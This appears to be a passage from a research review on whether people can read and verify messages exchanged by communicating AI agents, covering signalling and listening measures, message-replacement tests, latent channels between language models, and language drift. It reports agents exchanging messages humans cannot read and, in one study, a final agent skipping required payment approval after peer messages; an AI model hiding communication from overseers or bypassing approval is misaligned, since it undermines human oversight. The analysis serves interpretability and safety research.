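The agents win all four rounds, yet the receiver never responds to a signal as the sender would have. If X assumed that Y understood signals as X does, it would get the task backwards. X sends A when the light is red, takes A to mean "close", and earns a reward, so it would infer that red requires closing the switch. A person who learned the signals by watching X respond to them would make the same mistake.

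X and Y have in effect settled on two codes, one for messages from X to Y and one for messages from Y to X. They can succeed without the codes matching, as long as each code works. If each code is settled independently by chance, the two will match about half the time, which fits the 49%. A dictionary with separate entries for each sender would be perfectly accurate here. It is a mistake to compile one dictionary for both senders, much as it was a mistake to compile one for both topics when agents used different codes for fruit and tools.

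When a third agent joined and all three played for another 10,000 rounds, the average reward recovered only to 0.80, because the newcomer faced two conflicting codes. In the example, it should open the switch when it receives A from X and close it when it receives A from Y. It can't do both, because the agents choose their actions by the signal alone, not by who sent it. X or Y would have to change its habits. The training setup may have made this harder than necessary, because the agents stopped experimenting at random after the first 5,000 rounds and had large totals of past reward behind their old habits. But groups that had started with a shared code didn't have this difficulty.

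Kondylidis and colleagues propose starting with three agents that all interact with each other. With three agents, X and Y both send signals to Z. Z responds to signal A in only one way, so X and Y must use A for the same light. The same is true of every other pair of senders, so the whole group shares one code. In their experiment, these groups earned an average reward of 0.99 and met the sender's intent 98% of the time. After a fourth agent joined, both measures recovered to 0.99.

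The reasoning no longer holds if two of the three agents never interact. If X and Y exchange signals only with Z, they still have to send the same code, but Z can reply in a different one. Kondylidis and colleagues tried this, and the intent was met only half the time. When all three agents interacted afterwards, the average reward was 0.71. A group of four had the same problem when it was split into two pairs and agents communicated only with the other pair, so adding agents does not solve the problem by itself.

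The remedy also requires the agents to interact in every state that matters, since a group that never sees a green light can't reveal a disagreement about it. The agents must also be unable to tell who is speaking. A neural network that recognised its partners could learn a separate code for each one, and misunderstandings might then survive in a group of any size. Kondylidis and colleagues confirmed their findings with three states and with unequal rewards, but they tested only very small settings and left experiments with people for future work.

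The remedy makes agents agree with each other, not with a human reader, and this matters most for the second premise. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents agreed almost perfectly, yet "dog" was still the wrong reading. The remedy would help a reader mainly by making one dictionary valid for the whole group, but someone would still have to make sure the entries were correct.

### A code with no single-word translation

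Even a reader who knows which agent is speaking may be wrong about what kind of thing its symbols stand for. In one task in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026), a drone can see which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. At each step, the drone sends one of four symbols. The pairs reached the goal about 98% of the time. Since there are four symbols and four sectors, the obvious guess is that each symbol names a sector.

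Chauhan and Bera recorded the symbols from 25 separately trained pairs and tested several possible meanings. For each, they built the best table for translating symbols into meanings and measured how much more often it was right than always guessing the most common answer.

| Possible meaning | Improvement over guessing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sector that contains the goal | 17.6 |
| Direction in which the vehicle must steer | 16.7 |
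| Whether it must turn left or right | 5.8 |
| Distance to the goal | 2.1 |
| Time elapsed | 1.1 |
| Whether the vehicle already points the right way | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The symbols carried about as much information about steering as about location. Chauhan and Bera conclude that the code is "neither a pure sector name nor a pure control signal". In another test of these agents, always guessing the most common sector was right 44.5% of the time. If that figure is typical, a code that only named the sector would have improved on such guessing by about 55 percentage points, three times as much as this code did.

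The first two meanings overlap because the goal's location partly determines which way the vehicle has to steer, so some of the information about one may come from the other. The figures don't separate them. But neither meaning fits on its own. A drone that only named the goal's sector would repeat one symbol for the whole journey, whereas one that only gave steering directions would change symbols as the vehicle turned. An operator who translated a symbol as "north" would sometimes think the goal was in the north when the drone was correcting the vehicle's course. The translation also wouldn't work for another pair, because the codes from separate training runs were mutually unintelligible.

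### The reply that meaning is use

One might object that all this holds the agents to the wrong standard. Lewis thought a signal means whatever the players' convention makes it mean, and these agents have conventions that work. On this view, symbol 12 never had to mean "dog" or anything else in English, because its meaning is just its use in the game. The drone's symbols mean whatever helps the vehicle reach the goal, and X and Y don't misunderstand each other.

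Chauhan and Bera provide some theoretical support for this. They proved that when agents can send only a limited amount of information, an optimal message depends on what helps the receiver choose its actions, not on everything the sender observes. We should therefore expect a good code to be roughly a mixture of location and steering, and a lack of names for objects doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. A correct reading can also be a phrase, such as "birds on branches", if the sender really uses the symbol that way.

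If the meaning of g is only how the sender has used it so far, knowing that meaning may not help a reader predict what the agents will do next. "Red square" and "square" are both correct if they fit the same 200 messages. The reader has no reason to prefer either, and so can't predict whether the sender will use g for a blue square. Similarly, "black dog" and "dark thing on a pale background" can fit the same past messages but lead to different predictions for a killer whale on a pale background.

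A supporter of the view could say that use includes what the agents would do in cases that haven't come up yet. This is more plausible, but it makes at least one reading of g false, and the reader still has to find out which. The rescue robots' operator could avoid the problem by defining K as "whatever the sender sends before its partner moves forward". That definition would fit every search so far but wouldn't tell the operator whether the cell ahead was clear.

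## Whether the messages affect what the agents do

The third premise, that the messages affect what the agents do, concerns the receiver, but most attempts to read a code study the sender. Even a correct table of message meanings does not help if the receiver ignores the messages, as the rescue robot did when it followed its partner's headlamp into a blocked cell.

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which the sender's messages depend statistically on what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which the receiver's behaviour changes when the message changes. They surveyed the measures researchers were using in 2019 and found that most covered only signalling. Their experiment showed that signalling can arise without listening, even though an agent gains nothing by signalling to a partner that ignores it. Evidence of signalling is therefore not enough to show that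 messages affect the receiver's behaviour.

### Measuring signalling and listening

A common measure of positive signalling is speaker consistency (SC), the mutual information between the sender's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a)p(m))].

The sum covers every combination of action and message, and p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the sender sends m and then does a. Suppose a sender goes left in half of all rounds and right in the other half, and always announces its move. Two of the four combinations then each occur in half of the rounds, and the other two never occur. Each of the first two adds ½ × log₂(0.5/0.25), or ½, so speaker consistency is 1 bit, which is enough to tell a listener which way the sender will go.

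The receiver does not appear in this calculation. To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC), which Peters and colleagues say another group introduced independently. The experimenter stops a round just before the receiver acts, gives it each possible message in turn, and records how likely it is to take each action. The formula is the same as for speaker consistency, except that a is now the receiver's action and

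p(a, m) = p(a | m)p(m),

where p(a | m) comes from the replacements and p(m) is the probability that the sender would have sent m in that round. The experimenter calculates the result separately for each round and then takes the average.

Suppose the sender is equally likely to send A or B, and the receiver goes left 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. The receiver goes left half the time overall, so CIC is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 0.53 bits. If the receiver instead goes left 70% of the time after either message, CIC is 0, because p(a, m) equals p(a)p(m) for every combination and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The sender could have a speaker consistency of 1 bit in both cases.

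Lowe and colleagues describe how a log of past rounds can show no link between messages and the receiver's actions even when the receiver listens closely. Suppose the sender truthfully announces left or right, and the receiver does best by going that way in half of the rounds and the opposite way in the rest. A perfect receiver will go left half the time after either announcement, so the pooled log will show no connection.

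A log can show a link between messages and actions even when the receiver ignores the messages, although Lowe and colleagues count such a link as sufficient evidence of listening. If the sender's headlamp usually points at clear cells, a robot that follows the beam instead will usually go forward after K and stop after L. Its log will look much like that of a robot that acts on the messages.

CIC can also miss a strong response to a rare message, because it weights each message by how often the sender would send it. If the sender in the example sent A 99% of the time, CIC would fall from 0.53 to about 0.02 bits, even if the receiver responded to A and B exactly as before. L, the message that prevents accidents, would be rare in a building that is mostly clear.

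The one-step version also misses messages that affect what the receiver does later. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a version for longer exchanges, which measures how much the uncertainty about the receiver's action falls when its history includes the messages. The researchers built this measure into training to encourage receivers to listen, so a high score for these agents is partly a product of their training and doesn't show that the messages were worth listening to.

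### Informative messages that nobody used

In Lowe and colleagues' main experiment, two agents played a different game in every round. Each chose among two, four or eight actions, and a table of random payoffs determined what each earned from every combination of choices. Both agents could see all the payoffs. Before they acted, one sent a symbol and the other replied. Their interests only partly overlapped, but each could gain by knowing what the other was about to do.

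When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate, presumably because they could get used to each other's moves. When the payoffs were random, they seemed to learn to communicate. Speaker consistency ranged from 0.19 to 0.54 nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats), compared with at most 0.016 for random messages. A plot of one pair's behaviour showed one of the agents clearly signalling its next action.

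They then measured CIC over 1,000 test games and found that changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent in the great majority of games. They also trained new pairs in which each agent received a random symbol instead of the one its partner had sent.

| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games where changing the message had almost no effect | 89.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
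| Speaker consistency, normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Speaker consistency, scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Speaker consistency, message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Speaker consistency, separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

When the messages were scrambled, so that they couldn't help anyone, the senders' symbols still predicted the senders' moves about as well as before. Scrambling also hardly changed the agents' earnings. When they had two actions to choose from, they averaged 1.43 per round with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

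The last two rows of the table show where the signalling came from. Each agent used one network, with a final shared layer that fed two outputs, one for actions and one for messages. To choose actions well, the network had to represent its inputs in the shared layer so that situations calling for different actions were easy to tell apart. The message output used the same layer, so its symbols also tended to vary with the action.

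Suppose a number in the shared layer is +1 when the agent is about to go left and −1 when it is about to go right. The message output multiplies this number by untrained weights, say 0.7 for symbol A and −0.2 for symbol B, and converts the two scores into probabilities with a softmax. The agent will send A about 71% of the time before going left and 29% of the time before going right. A reader could list A in a table as "I'm going left" and be right more often than not, even though the agent was never rewarded for conveying this.

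When Lowe and colleagues gave messages and actions separate networks, speaker consistency nearly vanished in the games with two and eight actions and fell by about three-quarters in the game with four. They found the same pattern when agents played repeatedly and remembered the last five rounds. Sharing layers between outputs is common in reinforcement learning, so similar false signals could well appear elsewhere, though Lowe and colleagues don't claim that this fault is common.

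### Why the lowest score was not zero

Lowe and colleagues report a minimum CIC of 1.386 for the game with two actions, 1.792 for four and 2.303 for eight. They say CIC takes this minimum value when changing the message has no effect. But their printed formula gives 0 in that case, as does the step-by-step version in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), which treats all signals as equally likely.

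The three minimums are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols available in the three games. They can't be mutual information as the formula defines it. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the actions or of the messages, whichever is smaller (*Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels*, 2023). With two actions, the limit is ln 2, or 0.693, which is half the smallest of the three minimums.

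The most likely explanation is that the program added a constant. For example, if it treated M messages as equally likely and divided by p(m) one time too many, an ignored message would contribute ln M instead of 0. Subtracting this constant from the average of 1.408 for the game with two actions leaves a real influence of only 0.022 nats, or about 0.03 bits.

The constant also affects the percentages in the table. Lowe and colleagues counted a game as showing no effect if its CIC was less than 2% above the minimum. With two actions, 2% of 1.386 is 0.028 nats, so a game would still count as showing no effect if the receiver went left 61% of the time after half of the messages and 39% after the others. "Almost no effect" therefore slightly understates the effect in some games. The conclusion still holds, because the average influence was tiny and scrambling the messages made no difference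 to the agents' earnings.

### When agents have a reason to listen

The receivers ignored the senders' symbols even though the symbols contained information. Lowe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an agent's action from what its partner could see. Removing the message from its input hardly reduced the network's accuracy. Both agents could see the payoffs, which already showed what each was likely to do, so the messages were redundant.

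The agents in the game with fruit and tools had more reason to listen, because neither could see what the other held. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, compared pairs that trained with a working channel and pairs that trained without one. Agents with memory chose the better tool 97.4% of the time with the channel and 88.5% without it. (The second figure is high because some tools are useful for most fruit.)

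To check that messages were responsible, Bouchacourt and Baroni compared the receiver's response to the actual message with its average response to replacement messages. They drew the replacements from all ten symbols with equal probability, which avoids the problem with rare messages. In 78% of games, each agent sent at least one message that clearly influenced the other, compared with about 4% of games between agents trained without a channel. The agent with the fruit influenced the agent with the tools more than the reverse, probably because the agent with the tools usually made the choice.

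*Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (Turkcan, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that communicate in ordinary text. In a traffic-light simulation, the agent at each junction could see only its own camera feed, so it could miss a blocked street that drivers were heading for. In ten severe scenarios, passing on warnings reduced the average delay per person by about 24 seconds (standard error 7). In two other tasks, the acting agent could already see what it needed, and withholding messages made no clear difference.

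Like the agents with fruit and tools, each rescue robot needs to know what its partner can see. But the receiver needs the messages less when it can get the same information from another source, such as the headlamp beam. Fitting each robot with a better camera could also reduce this need, even with no change to the code.

### Deleting a message or replacing it

Researchers often test whether communication matters by switching the channel off. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening by how much more reward the agents earn with the channel on. It also describes a blind agent that turned towards its prey one step after its partner announced the sighting. The agent had no other way to know about the sighting, so it was probably listening. However, a gain in reward can't show which messages produced it, and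 deleting messages from agents that have learned to expect them is risky.

Lowe and colleagues warn that replacing messages with rows of zeros may lower the receiver's performance even if the messages contained nothing useful, because a row of zeros is unlike anything the receiver encountered in training. Yet their own formal definition of positive listening compares the receiver's behaviour after a real message with its behaviour after a row of zeros, so it is open to the same error. They recommend training a second pair of agents from scratch without a channel. This comparison can show whether a channel helps agents in general, but an operator wants to know whether this particular pair uses its messages.

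*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) shows how large the error can be. It studies LatentMAS, a system in which language models exchange latent messages, which are internal numerical states instead of text. Each message is a key–value cache, the numbers that a transformer stores about everything it has processed so far, and the receiver continues from it. On multiple-choice medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros reduced accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, but replacing it with the cache from a different question reduced accuracy only from 75.2% to 74.8%, a difference easily explained by chance. The receiver apparently needed a well-formed cache, but it made little difference which question the cache was about. The test with zeros alone would therefore have overstated how much the receiver relied on the sender's work on the question.

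A good replacement is therefore a message that the sender might have sent. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the caches within each batch of questions so that each receiver got a cache from a different question. The caches themselves were unchanged, so the receivers encountered nothing unfamiliar.

Even realistic replacements can differ in what they measure. In another of their tests, the sender saw a list of four invented names, each with an invented code word. The receiver saw only a code word and had to pick the matching name from four options. With a model called Qwen3-8B, the results over 1,500 trials were:

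| What the receiver got | Correct answers | Apparent benefit of the real message |
|---|---|---|
| The real message | 100% | – |
| A message about a list that couldn't answer the question | 24% | 76 points |
| The message from a different question | 11% | 89 points |
| Zeros | 2% | 98 points |

A receiver with no information should get 25% by guessing. The irrelevant list lowered its accuracy to almost exactly that level, so the 76-point drop is the fairest estimate of how much the sender's information helped. The message from a different question lowered accuracy further because it misled the receiver, which about 64% of the time gave the answer that would have been right for the other list. That is strong evidence that the receiver uses the messages, but the drop combines the loss of good information with the harm done by bad information. With zeros, the receiver did far worse than guessing,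 presumably because it could seldom produce a valid answer.

Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of test on two other systems for latent messages. In one, accuracy was about 9 points higher with the real message than with a message from a different question. In the other, the real message made no detectable difference, although the receiver needed the information just as much. A receiver's need for information makes it more likely to use messages, but the channel must still deliver something it can use.

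### Splitting the effect of a latent message

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, carried the distinction between signalling and listening over to language models in more detail. They too studied LatentMAS, and tested the receiver in four settings: with no message, with the sender's message about the current problem, with the sender's message about another problem of similar length, and with a message that the receiver had generated for itself using the same amount of computation. They used five measures:

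| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message, and whether the sender's own answer was correct |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with none |
| Causal influence of communication | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with another problem's |
| Content-attributable gain | The receiver's accuracy with the current message and with another problem's |
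| Self-substitution gap | The receiver's accuracy with the current message and with its own |

Their version of CIC is a direct comparison between the receiver's predictions under two kinds of message, so its values are not comparable with Lowe and colleagues'. The fourth measure is the most useful here, because it allows Zhang and Emu to divide any change in accuracy into two parts. One is the change that remains when the message is about the wrong problem. The other is the further change when the message is about the right one. In percentage points, the results were:

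| Test and model | Total change | With another problem's message | From the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics), Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

The one-point change in the first row is the sum of two larger, opposing effects of the messages. Receiving a message of any kind made the smaller model worse at school mathematics, and receiving the right one recovered most of the loss.

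In the third row, more than half of the 15-point gain remained when the message was about another problem. Taking the whole gain as evidence that the sender passed on something valuable about the problem would therefore be the opposite mistake. Zhang and Emu mention extra computation and reused context as ways a message might help without conveying the sender's conclusions.

The content of the message helped, but there is no sign that it had to come from another agent. On school mathematics, the smaller model did 2 points worse with the sender's message than with one it had generated itself, a difference that could be due to chance.

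These samples were small. The 15-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to nine problems out of 60, and the 95% confidence interval for the part due to content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points. Cheng and colleagues used 500 problems and five runs for each comparison. On school mathematics, they found that the right content raised the smaller model's accuracy by 1.5 points but made no difference to the larger model, which scored 93.68% with either message. The two audits used different settings, but the larger audit suggests that content does affect the smaller model's accuracy on this test, by considerably less than 5 points.

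How strongly a receiver reacted to a message was also a poor guide to its accuracy. In some of Zhang and Emu's runs, the message greatly changed the receiver's prediction of the first word of its reply without improving its answers, while in others that prediction hardly changed and accuracy rose. The third premise requires messages to influence behaviour, but researchers have to choose which behaviour to measure. For the rescue robots, it should be where they drive.

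### A case where the content mattered

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) found much clearer evidence that receivers use the content of latent messages. Diffusion language models start with a masked text and revise it repeatedly, instead of writing one word after another. In this study, a trained adapter compresses one model's internal state into four short vectors and passes them to another model while both are still revising.

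In the paper's most realistic test, answering a science question required two facts, and each agent had only one of them. The receiver chose the right answer out of eight 72.6% of the time with no message, 80.8% with the sender's message, and 46.8% with a message about a different question. The 34-point difference between the right and wrong messages shows that the receiver used the content. If the benefit had come merely from extra computation, the wrong message should have helped about as much as the right one. The 8-point difference between the right message and none is a better guide to how much the receiver gained.

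Gazzaev and colleagues also changed the messages more precisely, using a simpler task. They replaced a fact that only the sender could see and changed nothing on the receiver's side. The receiver changed its answer 89% of the time, and 73% of the time it chose the answer that the new fact implied. This is more informative than a random replacement because it shows that the answer changes in the way the new content implies.

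The timing of messages also mattered. On the science questions, a single message just before the final answer raised accuracy to 87.8%, higher than four rounds of exchange did. In another task, one agent knew which code was wanted and the other had the table of codes. The agents solved it every time with two-way exchange, but a single late message left accuracy at 10.8%, about the same as no message. A test that changed only the last message of an exchange could therefore miss an earlier message that affected the answer.

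The researchers trained the channel with supervision for each task, so the messages were not an emergent language. People could not read or translate the messages, but the study still showed that they affected behaviour. The third premise can therefore be true when the first is false.

### Replacing messages that people can read

The same methods work on text. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) tested teams of language models in which the last agent had to carry out a task, such as a payment, that might require approval first. Zhu saved the message from the other agents and ran the last agent with that message, with no message, and with a neutral message in the same format. In teams of four, the last agent broke the rules in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with none. The estimated effect of the real message is therefore about 20 percentage points if it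 is deleted and about 16 if it is replaced. The estimates differ because even a neutral message made violations slightly more common than no message did.

The messages changed what these agents did, and often made them less safe. In an exploratory analysis, the effect depended strongly on whether the message recommended checking for approval or going straight ahead. In other tasks, where the last agent couldn't find the safe procedure without help, the real message raised safe completion by 74 points. Zhu designed the tasks to produce both situations, so the figures don't show how common either would be in practice.

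Text also makes it easier to tell which part of a message has the effect. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied debates between language models and gave the receiving model another model's full response, only its final answer, only its reasoning, or nothing. The reasoning had most of the influence. The apparent source also mattered. When the researchers relabelled another model's response as the receiver's own earlier one, without changing the text, the receiver's odds between answers shifted by a factor of two to four.

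*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses seven versions of each prompt to separate these influences. They include the partner's real message, unrelated text presented as the partner's, and the partner's words presented as the receiver's own. The first two differ only in content, so comparing them shows how content affects the receiver's behaviour when the label stays the same.

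Agents can also respond to messages that nobody intended as messages. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models exchange ten numbers before choosing whether to cooperate. When the researchers told the models to communicate, the receiver's choice depended on the numbers in 21 of the 60 testable combinations of model, game and personality. When they told the models only to output random numbers, the choice depended on the numbers in 23 of 57 combinations. When the numbers came from a random number generator, it depended on them in none of 53.

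The experiment found a statistical link but did not include a replacement test. Because the second model chose its numbers after seeing the first's, some of the link could come from the first model acting on its own numbers, which the second had echoed. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to test only the channel that the designers meant the agents to use.

For the rescue robots, an operator could run a replacement test in a simulator. The operator would pause a search just before the receiver moves, change K to L, leave the headlamp beam where it is, and resume the search. Both symbols are normal messages, so the change wouldn't confuse the receiver as a missing signal might. If the receiver still goes forward, it is following something other than the message. The test should include many searches in which the beam and the message conflict, because the receiver may follow the message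 only when the beam is out of sight.

The operator would also have to repeat the test whenever the robots were trained further. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) measured CIC while a new agent learned to navigate with the help of a guide. In all but one of the tasks, the guide's influence tended to fall as the learner became more confident in its own decisions. The guide had already been trained, so an observer who studied only its messages would have had no reason to suspect that they were influencing the learner less.

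## Agents that start from human language

The messages would be easier to read if researchers chose the language and trained the agents to use it. The operator of the rescue robots would have a dictionary before the first search. Someone would have to supply the meanings, so the agents would no longer be unsupervised in the sense of learning without labels. That may be a minor drawback if a fixed language doesn't make the agents much worse at their task and the words keep their meanings during training.

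### Teaching agents a small vocabulary

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) taught teams of agents a simple language while the agents learned to act. In one task, four predators had to find and catch two prey on an 18×18 grid, and each predator could see only the 5×5 area around it. The language had six words: Prey, North, South, East, West and Center. The researchers wrote a program, called an oracle, that turned any observation into a correct description such as "Prey North".

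Each agent learned in three ways at once. It learned where to move from reward, using a multi-agent version of PPO. It also learned to reproduce the oracle's description of whatever it saw. To understand incoming messages, it trained one network to encode descriptions and another to encode observations, so that matching pairs had similar encodings and mismatched pairs had different ones. Both kinds of language training used the oracle's examples rather than reward.

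Toquebiau and colleagues compared these agents with agents that had no communication channel and with three kinds that invented their own continuous messages. Over seven training runs per task, the language-trained agents reached the best final performance in all five tasks and learned fastest in three. Their messages averaged 1.19 words, while the invented messages contained two or four numbers. Even "Prey North" takes two words, so the agents presumably often had nothing to report.

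These agents benefited from a consistent description of the features that mattered, not from English in particular. Their networks began with no knowledge of any language, so "North" was only a number to them, and they should have learned equally well if the researchers had replaced it with "Zog" throughout. In a further test on the predator task, agents that learned the descriptions but couldn't send messages did better than agents that neither learned the descriptions nor sent messages. Agents that broadcast their raw observations did worse than agents that used the language, although the raw observations contained more information.

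One of the three kinds of invented message also used the oracle, because training pulled each message towards a numerical encoding of the right description. It usually did best of the three but stayed well behind the language-trained agents, and in one task it did little better than having no channel. The extra supervision therefore doesn't explain all of the language-trained agents' advantage. But the agents can't distinguish words that are familiar to people from words that aren't, so designers who use a fixed code may as well choose familiar ones.

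The oracle also provides a way to check whether a human reading of the messages is correct. Agents that wrote their own messages did about as well as agents whose messages came from the oracle, so their descriptions were presumably accurate enough for the task. An operator would want a more direct measure, such as how often an agent sent "Prey North" when the prey was somewhere else.

A fixed language should also help agents from different teams understand each other. Toquebiau and colleagues tested this with cross-play, which means combining agents from separate training runs. They formed teams of four from one, two, three or four runs and gave each combination 25,000 rounds of the predator task. Agents with invented codes did clearly worse as the teams became more mixed. The language-trained agents had the highest success rate in every combination, and it fell only moderately. Some of this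 drop was probably unrelated to language, since teams also develop habits of movement, and even agents without a channel did slightly worse with strangers. An operator who retrained the language-trained agents could keep the same dictionary, whereas Levy and colleagues had to train a new translator for each pair of agents.

The paper also reports that the agents can interact better with humans, although no people took part in the test. The researchers put trained agents in an empty grid, gave them messages announcing prey to the north, south, east or west, and measured how much each message changed the probability of each move compared with no message. The agents generally became more likely to move towards the announced prey. This is good evidence of positive listening, because the agents responded to each word according to its ordinary meaning.

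The response to "Prey West" was less clear. These agents already tended to go left when no message arrived, and the researchers measured relative changes, which are more limited for actions that are already likely. A probability of 50% can at most double, while a probability of 10% can increase tenfold. The experiment does not establish whether a person could usefully direct the agents during a real game.

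The vocabulary was also very narrow because the designers deliberately limited it to things that mattered for the task. A predator could report where it saw prey, but not what it planned to do or that it was stuck. If the rescue robots had a similar language with words only for "clear" and "blocked", they would have no word for water. Someone has to foresee what the agents will need to communicate, much as the methods for extracting dictionaries require someone to list the possible meanings.

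### The reported penalty of 50.5%

*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* reports the opposite, that agents using an invented code were 50.5% more efficient than agents using a code defined by people. If readable codes are really that much less efficient, companies would have a strong incentive to avoid them.

In this experiment, two agents started in fixed corners of a 5×5 grid and had to stand on a treasure at the same moment. Each could see the treasure and its own position, but not its partner. At every step, each agent sent one of four symbols. With the predefined code, the symbol gave the direction of the treasure from the sender, as one of four quadrants. With the invented code, the agents learned what to send. Over the last 100 of 500 training episodes, averaged across ten runs, they took 28.7 steps with the invented code and 43.2 with the predefined one. The difference of 14.5 steps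 is 50.5% of 28.7. (The paper's conclusion also calls this "50.5% fewer steps" for the invented code, but going from 43.2 to 28.7 is a reduction of about 34%.)

The comparison is seriously flawed because the task doesn't require communication. Both agents can see the treasure, which is never more than eight steps from either corner, and an agent that arrives first can wait. A pair that ignored every message could therefore finish in eight steps or fewer. The agents made 10% of their moves at random, but this would add only a few steps. Even the better group took more than three times as long as necessary, so neither had learned the task well. The gap may show only that one group was learning faster when training stopped.

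The experiment also had no comparison group without messages, so it can't show whether the invented code helped the agents or the predefined one hindered them. An irrelevant input can slow learning because the network has to learn to ignore it. The invented code may have been less of a distraction, since two of its four symbols made up 77% of all messages, while the predefined code used all four about equally.

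Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. It reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the invented symbols, compared with 1.8 bits for the predefined code, as a sign that the invented code had become richer. But the entropy of four symbols can't exceed log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of them account for 77% of messages, the maximum is about 1.78 bits, slightly less than the figure for the predefined code.

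The paper attributes the penalty to a "translation cost" that arises when agents have to force their internal processes into a human format. This explanation rests on a thought experiment in which the same agents first develop a private language and then have to give it up. In the actual experiment, separate agents trained with each code from the start, so none of them had anything to translate. The networks also received each symbol as a position in a list of four, so they couldn't distinguish a human-readable code from any other fixed code, just as the predators couldn't distinguish "North" from "Zog". Readability itself therefore can't have slowed these agents down.

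A fair test would use a task in which each agent needs information that only its partner has. It would include a group with no communication channel and train every group until it stopped improving. Toquebiau and colleagues came closer to this. In their study, agents using a fixed language did better than agents using invented ones, although the fixed-language agents had help from the oracle.

### Why words drift

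Toquebiau's agents kept learning from the oracle throughout training. Other researchers train agents on human language first and then improve them through reward. This often causes language drift, where the agents' messages move away from ordinary human usage. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) call drift a major obstacle to training language models through interaction, because agents trained to complete a task tend to invent their own language instead of using the one they were given.

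The formula for the average reward shows why reward alone doesn't hold words to their meanings:

average reward = Σ p(s) S(m | s) R(a | m) r(s, a).

The sum covers every situation s, message m and action a. S is the probability that the sender sends m in situation s, R is the probability that the receiver responds to m with a, and r is the reward for doing a in situation s. The message affects the agents' choices but doesn't appear in r. The average reward therefore stays the same if the sender swaps "clear" and "blocked" and the receiver swaps its responses, as with the two codes in the smallest signalling game.

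A word's meaning can start to shift when an accidental use of the word earns a reward, and nothing then brings the old meaning back. Suppose the rescue robots begin with three English words, "clear", "blocked" and "narrow", and the receiver slows down when it gets "narrow". They have no word for a survivor. When the sender sees a survivor in a clear cell, it nearly always sends "clear", but 2% of the time it sends "narrow" by chance. The receiver then slows down, notices the survivor and earns a large reward, so training makes the sender a little more likely to send "narrow" the next time it sees a survivor.

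PPO limits how far each batch can shift the policy, but the shifts add up. If the probability of sending "narrow" for a survivor grows by 20% per batch, it rises from 2% to about 77% in 20 batches. The receiver keeps finding survivors after "narrow", so it learns to stop and search. Sending "narrow" for a narrow gap then wastes time, so training pushes the sender to use "clear" instead. The reward rises at every stage, but "narrow" now means "survivor". An operator who read it in its ordinary English sense would mistakenly send a smaller robot to deal with a narrow gap.

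The drift in this example happens because the vocabulary lacked a useful distinction. A larger vocabulary would help but wouldn't remove the problem, because training on one message can also change others that share its weights, and reward won't correct the change as long as the receiver adapts to it.

The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes several attempts to limit drift by constraining how agents learn. One of them, supervised self-play, trains agents on the task and on human examples at the same time. The robots would keep practising on examples in which people had labelled narrow gaps "narrow", which would counteract the pull towards "survivor". Lu and colleagues found that training with this method can collapse at a late stage.

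Seeded iterated learning starts with a model trained on human data, the seed, and then alternates between training on the task and learning by imitation instead of combining them. It draws on a theory of how human languages evolve, in which each generation learns from a limited sample of what the previous one said, so regular patterns are more likely to survive than accidental ones. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports that the method preserved sentence structure and solved the task better than standard alternatives.

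However, Lu and colleagues found that seeded iterated learning makes the trained model assign lower probability to real human text, which they measured as a higher negative log-likelihood. They then combined the two methods to reduce the weaknesses of both, and showed that the combination was effective in a translation game.

Scores of this kind measure whether a model still handles human text well, not whether its words are true. A robot could keep an excellent score on a collection of human sentences while using "The cell ahead is clear" to describe blocked cells, because the sentence is good English whatever is in the cell. An anchor for meaning has to pair words with situations, as the oracle's descriptions did, and it works directly only for situations that the examples cover.

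### Shorthand among language models

Language models have already learned English from enormous amounts of text, so agents built on them may already satisfy the first of the five premises, provided they keep writing ordinary English. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on such agents, states that because they communicate in natural language, their interactions in simulations are "readable and interpretable by researchers". This reasonably describes most current systems, but several experiments show that agents can readily depart from ordinary English.

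In *Searching for Structure* (2024), language models learned artificial languages and used them in a referential game. The languages started without structure but developed enough of it through use for two models to communicate. Passing a language from one generation of models to the next made it easier to learn, but could also produce vocabularies unlike human ones.

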